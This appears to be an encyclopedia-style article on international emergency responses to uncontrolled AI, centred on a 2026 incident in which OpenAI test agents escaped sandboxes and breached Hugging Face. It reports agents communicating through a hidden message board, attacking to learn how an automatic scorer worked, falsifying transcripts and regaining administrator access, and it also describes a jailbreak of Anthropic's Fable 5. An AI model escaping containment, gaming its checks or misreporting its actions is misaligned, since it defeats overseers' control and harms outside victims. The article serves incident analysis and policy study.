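# Coordinated international response to an uncontrolled AI system

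## What an uncontrolled AI emergency is and what a response must do

A coordinated international response to an uncontrolled AI system is emergency action by several countries to stop an AI system that its developer can no longer stop alone. Governments might order companies to switch off computers, suspend customer accounts, block network connections or delete copies of the system. No group of countries has carried out such a response, so the evidence on how one would work comes from smaller incidents, exercises, engineering, law and emergencies in other fields.

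An AI system is uncontrolled when it acts against the intentions of its developer or operator and they cannot promptly stop it. Loss of control is a wider term for any event or condition in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. It comes in degrees, and the leading definitions differ in how severe it must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same words. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that an incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's database against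 explicit instructions could meet the European definition, read broadly, but not the stricter one. The broader definition is more useful for emergency planning, because a government that waits until there is no clear path to regaining control will respond too late.

People can also lose control gradually, without any incident, by handing decisions to AI systems until nobody can follow or reverse those decisions. Researchers call this passive loss of control, as distinct from active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes human oversight. An emergency shutdown is mostly the wrong response to passive loss of control.

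Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties that could lead to the active kind of loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. Two of the studies covered autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep running, and their results conflicted. All the models studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to December 2025, described current systems as lacking the capabilities for loss of control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems, as Verma (2026) recounts in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*; OpenAI's test agents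 did so in July. These events make the older assessments outdated, but they do not by themselves show whether AI systems can replicate autonomously, because an agent can reach an outside system while the model behind it stays where it was.

### Where the model runs

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in the model's network, and training adjusts the weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

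Suitable hardware means compute, which is the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. These chips are usually in data centres. Running a model means loading its weights onto the chips and calculating its output piece by piece. If nobody is running a model, it is just a stored file and does nothing.

An AI agent is a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight. Typically, the model produces an instruction, ordinary software carries it out (such as by sending a message or renting a server), and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next instruction. The machine where an agent acts can therefore be in a different country from the machine that runs its model, and much of what a response can achieve depends on this separation.

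The first case is a system that misbehaves on its developer's own machines. In December 2025, a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was given a routine bug to fix. It deleted the production environment in order to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as typical of failures after deployment. The company that suffers such an accident can also shut the system down, so foreign governments have little to do beyond looking after affected customers.

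If an agent has reached other companies' machines but the model's weights are still on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the agent by shutting down the model, because the agent needs it for every further step. But any stolen passwords, new accounts, and programs that run without the model will remain. The developer has no right to search the other companies' machines, and their owners may not know that anything happened.

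The hardest situation is a model running on hardware its developer does not control, because the developer cannot shut it down. Only those who control the chips, the power or the network connection can stop it, and they may fall under several governments' jurisdiction. Models with published weights are in this position from the start; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall them after release.

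Bollinger and colleagues argue that stolen weights are becoming a less central worry because the most capable models now rely on heavy computation at the time of use. An agent that depends on one must keep sending requests to a small number of cloud providers, which could notice. If this is right, those providers could end many emergencies by closing accounts. The argument is weaker for a smaller model that runs on modest hardware, and the same authors find that outsiders can observe less as a system moves from cloud hosting to fully local machines.

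### Degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 publications to find out what writers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they derived a scale with two dimensions, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

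The lowest level is *deviation*, an event that causes some harm but is easy to contain. Stix and colleagues set its upper limit at roughly $1.4 billion in losses, a figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. They do not count deviation as loss of control, but say some deviations may be early warnings. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and includes eight of the 12 scenarios. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and total, as in human extinction, and includes the other four.

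The scale uses the same damage estimate for persistence as for severity because separate data were lacking, so every scenario on the chart is as persistent as it is severe. That leaves no clear place for an escaped model that has done almost no damage but is very hard to stop, which is how an emergency may well look when governments first hear of it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers catastrophic incidents in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly. It sorts them into three classes by how much infrastructure the response has to disrupt. It then divides each class into adversarial incidents, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, and accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for humans to oversee.

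| Class | Disruption that the incident justifies | Measures against an adversarial system | Measures for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools as countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, confinement of the software, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on data centres, networks or robots | Splitting or closing networks, denial of compute, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, emergency controls on compute |
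| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions, separation of infrastructure across borders |

The measures for accidental incidents trip automatically and reset quickly, like circuit breakers on a stock exchange. Those for adversarial incidents escalate in steps, and officials authorise each step and hold it until they have verified that the threat is gone. Under Gruetzemacher's rule of proportion, a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident approaches the damage the measures would do. Only extreme damage would justify Class 2 measures, because cutting power would disrupt medical care, food and water for possibly billions of people.

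The scheme fits small but scattered incidents less well. Closing three customer accounts at cloud companies in two countries is as mild as anything in Class 0, but it involves several facilities and needs foreign help, which the scheme includes only from Class 1 upwards. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump between one data centre and many. An early international response would have to operate between those two levels, using narrow measures in several places at once.

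The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses another scale, with five levels. The level rises as warning signs become more widespread and consistent, and at the highest level corrective measures no longer work. Two governments using different scales could disagree about whether the same facts amount to an emergency.

### The tasks, and what each asks of other countries

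Someone first has to detect that a system is out of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that detection is weak. It relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Experts do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. After interviewing 14 practitioners, Bollinger and colleagues rated detecting a system that is replicating across infrastructure as hardly feasible from public sources but highly feasible with a regulator's access to private data. Cloud companies and firms that sell access to models hold the most revealing records, so other countries need to be able to make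 these companies search them and to lawfully share what is found.

The warning then has to reach somebody with the power to act. RAND's researchers found no consistent approach to escalation in companies' safety frameworks and no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap in the law. Under California's SB 53, the theft or escape of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the EU's AI Act also requires actual harm in most cases. A developer can detect that its weights have left but usually cannot see what happens on the machines they reach, so it might have no duty to report when foreign help would do the most good. Gomez and colleagues propose that loss of developer control, or the escape of weights,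 should trigger escalation at once, even if nobody has confirmed harm.

Some governments have begun to write procedures for AI emergencies. China's standards committee TC260 issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). However, a national guide does not oblige foreign cloud companies to respond to requests for help.

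Identifying the source means establishing which model is involved, where it is running, and whether a person is directing it. Criminals running a stolen copy and a system acting on its own can leave similar traces at first but require different countermeasures. Applying Gruetzemacher's division between accidents and adversaries requires knowing which is involved, but the framework does not cover detection or verification. Investigators would have to match the developer's logs against customer, payment and traffic records in every country where the system may be running. Those countries must preserve the records before anyone deletes them and decide how far to trust a developer's account of its own failure.

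Containment stops the system from spreading or doing more harm before anyone has found every copy. The mildest tool is suspension, a temporary and reversible halt to an account, a service or a data centre. A shutdown order is a legally binding government instruction to stop. Somani and colleagues judged ordinary cybersecurity tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but possibly insufficient, and warned that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Countries need to coordinate their timing, because if one acts a day before its neighbour, a system that can move has a day to do so. Gruetzemacher concedes that no single nation could manage a major distributed incident without cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty, and lists the framework's failure to address international coordination among its main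 limitations.

After containment, responders have to remove the system's remaining copies. If governments lift restrictions while a working copy survives, they will have to contain the system again. In a hypothetical example from Gruetzemacher, a system splits its weights across many household devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the model. Nobody has demonstrated this in practice, but a simpler failure, such as overlooking one backup in one country, would do as much harm. Each country has to search machines under its own law, delete any copies it finds, and convince the others that it has done so.

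Restoring services is the last task, and the one most likely to divide governments. A suspended data centre may also have hosted services for hospitals, banks and shops unconnected to the incident, and the longer it takes to remove the AI system, the more harm the containment does. Gruetzemacher recommends bringing machines back in a restricted safe mode until technicians have verified them. Countries would still need to agree on who declares the danger over, and the country losing most from the outage will want to restore services first.

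### A scenario in four states

A hypothetical case shows how these tasks conflict. A company in state A has built a capable model. Agents running on the model obtain passwords, copy the weights out of the company's network, rent servers from cloud companies in states B and C, and gain access to servers in state D. The company notices and shuts down every copy it runs, but the others keep running. B and C are on good terms with A, and their cloud companies keep records and obey local orders. D does not cooperate. It is a haven, a jurisdiction where a system can keep running because the authorities will not or cannot stop it.

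In the first hour, the company knows which model has escaped, roughly what it can do and what hardware it needs. It can tell from its logs that a large file left the network, when, and to which addresses. Once warned, the cloud companies in B and C can see which accounts rented the machines, who appears to have paid, and how heavily the chips are being used. No one has all of this information at once, and Gomez and colleagues write that in such incidents generally, no single actor sees both the path the danger takes and the harm it causes.

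The company also cannot say how many copies exist or whether an outsider is helping. It cannot tell whether the agent is pursuing its assigned task by absurd means or will resist removal. There may be no damage yet, or there may be damage that a victim in a fifth country has not connected with AI. This could be what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period in which an escaped system is capable but still depends on machines that people can identify. Officials would have to decide whether to act within that window before most of these questions are answered.

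The most awkward question is whether the servers in D hold a complete copy of the weights or only relay traffic to the copies in B and C. If they only relay traffic, suspending a few accounts in two friendly countries stops the model. If they hold a full copy and have chips that can run it, the model keeps running in the one place where nobody will answer a request, and the suspensions may prompt it to spread.

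## The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's test agents and how it was stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers regard this as the first real-world case of loss of control.

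The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep a program away from other systems, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The main model involved was an experimental one that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). No model weights escaped, so once OpenAI discovered the activity, it could end the episode by stopping work on its own machines.

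### Warnings from May to early July

Most of the known timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on an internal server that OpenAI used to supply software packages to the sandboxes. The next day, other agents found such notes and started leaving their own, turning the server into a message board. On 26 May, agents reached the internet and created pages and small programs on the Hugging Face site, using login tokens that Hugging Face customers had accidentally made public. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the company had not allowed.

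Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that agents had also looked for vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's site in May. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected with the July intrusion, but it was the same kind of behaviour towards the same company more than six weeks earlier.

On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

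The agents' traffic then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. The next day responders discovered an unauthorised user account and signs that the agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. However, OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

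*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticised OpenAI for missing several chances to spot the activity. The record is arguably worse, because OpenAI staff did spot it in May, June and July. Escalation failed, and nobody who saw part of the problem both understood it and stopped the tests.

### The intrusion and Hugging Face's defence

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. Within 13 hours of the first commands, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

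METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they took part anyway.

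Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using an AI system that sorts through security alerts. The exact date of detection is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on about 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places detection "earlier this week", which suggests a day or two later. Either way, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days.

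Hugging Face's staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. When they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on the company's own hardware. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. Emergency responders elsewhere could run into the same filters and would lose time if they had not arranged access to a suitable model beforehand.

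Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but the attack had already weakened. A large share of the agents' runs had ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that METR and Redwood Research had identified. The two organisations do not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face's defence therefore does not fully explain the outcome, and its speed is a poor guide to how quickly a company could stop a similar attack at full strength.

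### How the two companies made the connection

When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it did not know who was behind the intrusion. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. It also did not know whether the attacker had removed the safeguards from a commercial model or was running a model with published weights.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.) Neither company realised at the time that OpenAI's agents had caused the breach.

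At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This attack was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI's later technical report makes clear that the company had not detected the attack on Hugging Face, though readers could easily have thought it had, because its first public statement said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems that day, the company might have taken even longer to find out about the attack on Hugging Face.

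OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself, took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. In a separate run that day, agents using a different experimental model found keys and code left behind by earlier agents that had already been stopped, and used them to regain administrator access.

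On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a hijacked account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that it had also found OpenAI's server name and the same hijacked account in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

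These delays can be worked out from OpenAI's timeline and the two companies' statements:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access (8 July) to OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 11 days 12 hours |
| First confidential data obtained from Hugging Face (11 July) to detection by Hugging Face | At most about 2 days |
| First confidential data obtained to OpenAI's alert | 8 days 7 hours |
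| First confidential data obtained to the companies making the connection (20 July) | About 9 days |
| Hugging Face's public notice (16 July) to the connection | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert to the start of its halt | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert to the shutdown of a last related version of the model (29 July) | 10 days |

The last delay is surprising because OpenAI controlled every machine involved. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the experimental model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. Finding the outside victims also took time. By 28 July, OpenAI had identified four accounts on four other services that the agents had used during the incident, and it was still notifying service owners.

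In the four-state scenario, the company in state A notices the escape and warns cloud companies in B and C. The July record suggests that the warning could come a week or more late, and that B and C might notice the damage first without knowing whom to call. Their cloud companies would then have to compare records with the company in A, a step that OpenAI and Hugging Face took only on 20 July. Those two companies were willing to help each other, and the response did not depend on any unwilling government, so it offers no guidance on how to deal with state D. A halt in A would also not stop copies of the model running elsewhere.

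### What governments did

The companies stopped the agents, and governments played only a small visible role. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement (local police, according to Booth) before it knew the source. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A police complaint is an awkward way to start an international response because it is meant to get a culprit prosecuted, while the urgent need is to find the machines and stop them.

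By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, 2026). The FBI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it was investigating (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to carry out long cyber operations, and OpenAI cited the results when it disclosed the incident. Neither Hugging Face's notice nor OpenAI's first statement names a French, British or EU agency as part of the response, though agencies may have been active out of public view.

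OpenAI did not have to report the escape. According to Booth, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure. A government that wanted to help in the first week would have depended on a complaint from Hugging Face, which could not name the source.

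### What the outside investigation could check

METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Because there was so much material, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

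About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, in which the agent appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They saw no agent successfully rewrite a transcript after the event, but they could not rule out more subtle tampering. Investigators abroad would rely on the same kind of logs, which are less useful as evidence if the system can alter them.

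The investigation did not assess how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI set the period, and it agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and remediation plans. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 for the analysis. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI had CrowdStrike, a security company advising it, validate key findings. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and when they acted therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

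### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now uses AI monitors to look for signs of dangerous behaviour in its models' written reasoning and actions, and is extending them to all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

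The rule changes what happens when people are unsure. On 19 July, it would have led to a pause by about 13:00, even allowing half an hour each for notification and assessment, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. The alert of 27 June is a harder case because the responders had a correct explanation for what they saw. A team that regards odd behaviour in a known test as a false alarm could make the same decision again. The rule is also easier to follow for an internal test, where pausing causes little disruption, than for a service that hospitals or banks use.

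OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but it is the company's own estimate. OpenAI is also deciding in advance who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. None of its examples of these decisions involves contacting a government.

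### Similar incidents inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Mythos model had also acted outside its limits. According to Booth, the company disclosed in April that the model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Anthropic found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was eating lunch in a park.

On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down a different internal deployment after realising that the model had escaped its sandbox. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which OpenAI did not monitor by default.

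The Mythos email reached someone who worked for the developer and could recognise what it meant, but an outsider might well have ignored it. Hugging Face investigated because it saw an intruder moving through its systems. An organisation that received only an odd message would have little reason to look for an AI developer behind it, and the developer could then take much longer to learn of the problem than OpenAI did in July.

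## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide

On 12 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. This is the only known case of a government order leading to a worldwide shutdown of leading AI models. Officials were worried that people would misuse the models, neither of which had escaped.

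The two models share one underlying system, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations for defensive work and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to the public. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

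### Amazon's warning and the letter

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with US officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) dates his first conversation with them to Thursday 11 June, while The Irish Times dates it to Friday. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow.

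The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios' *Scoop* that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If Commerce's own testers had cleared Fable, this request probably came after the launch. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat and got 90 minutes to pull the model. Both accounts could be true if officials first presented the jailbreak as a fault to repair, which would have given Anthropic little reason to prepare for a shutdown.

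The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page about three and a half hours later, at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The models may have gone offline before the notice was posted.

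Other companies sold access to the models. At 9:26 p.m., AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to Anthropic, posted a notice at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable were failing (Pingoru's *Netlify incident*, 2026). By then the model had been off for most of the night, and some businesses may have learned of the shutdown from error messages.

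### Eighteen days of talks and tests

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, held technical meetings there while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was at the G7 summit in France.

Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's findings on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company's first statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor, known flaws, not the exploit code.

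Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the jailbreak looks like a weak reason for a worldwide ban. However, this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic ran the model comparisons itself.

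On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 US companies and agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic confirms the date, as does Axios in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

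It is unclear why the administration lifted the restrictions. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. That wording could mean that the new classifier satisfied officials, or that they had reconsidered the original finding. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

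Officials had not agreed on a condition for lifting the order either. One told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times republished, that fixing the jailbreak could end the standoff. Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could work on the jailbreak but had no control over the government's security.

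### A licensing rule used as a shutdown order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security confidentially tells a specific company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that new regulations usually need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

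The order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. It did not formally require a shutdown, and US citizens and permanent residents could have gone on using the models if Anthropic had been able to identify them. In practice, the order forced a shutdown because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

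Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The second is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

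That regulation names particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreign national, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule is why the order applied to foreign employees in California.

Commerce also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export of the model. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using software remotely was not an export of the software, and a bill before Congress would give it power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own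 models on its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because, under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is more sympathetic to the government's legal position. He suggests that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers, which was in dispute. Model weights fit the law best, but they stayed on Anthropic's servers when customers used the models, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

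On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied with the order within hours, so doubts about its legality did not delay the shutdown. The episode does not show what would happen if a company fought such an order in court.

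### The case for the order and the objections

The government's case depended on what the underlying model could do. Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models' capabilities, and Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable. An administration official said that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, which would explain why Commerce did not act against competitors. Senior officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Semafor reported that the officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access, but the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter with it.

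More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, they argued that the models were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so, and that the order had taken useful tools away from defenders. Officials were considering everything the models could do without their safeguards, while the experts were considering what the reported jailbreak had exposed. The experts had better evidence about the jailbreak itself, but it does not settle whether a more serious bypass was likely.

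Anthropic also objected that it had received no specific reasons. The published letter named a danger but did not explain what foreign intelligence services might do with the models. A confidential letter to one company gave other developers no standard to follow. Some critics suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The administration denied any connection, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the order to that dispute.

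In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the criteria for restoring access, and whether Commerce had tested competing models against the same standard. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. He also testified that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Skipping that step saved time but removed an obvious opportunity for diplomats to point out how the order would affect allies.

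Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, and Anthropic repeated this while objecting that the order lacked a fair and transparent legal process. An emergency power could address much of that objection without becoming slower, for instance by requiring the government to share its evidence with the company immediately and publish its reasons within a few days.

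### Reactions abroad

Allied governments seem to have had little or no warning. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, reported that the cutoff had caught them unprepared. On Sunday 14 June the European Commission was still assessing the practical consequences for users. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the EU had negotiated over Mythos for weeks and lost access only days after Anthropic offered it.

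Fortune (2026) reported that European businesses had no warning and no means of appeal. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been piloting Fable when a foreign government switched it off. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so many customers had an alternative. Shutting down every model from a large developer would be far more disruptive.

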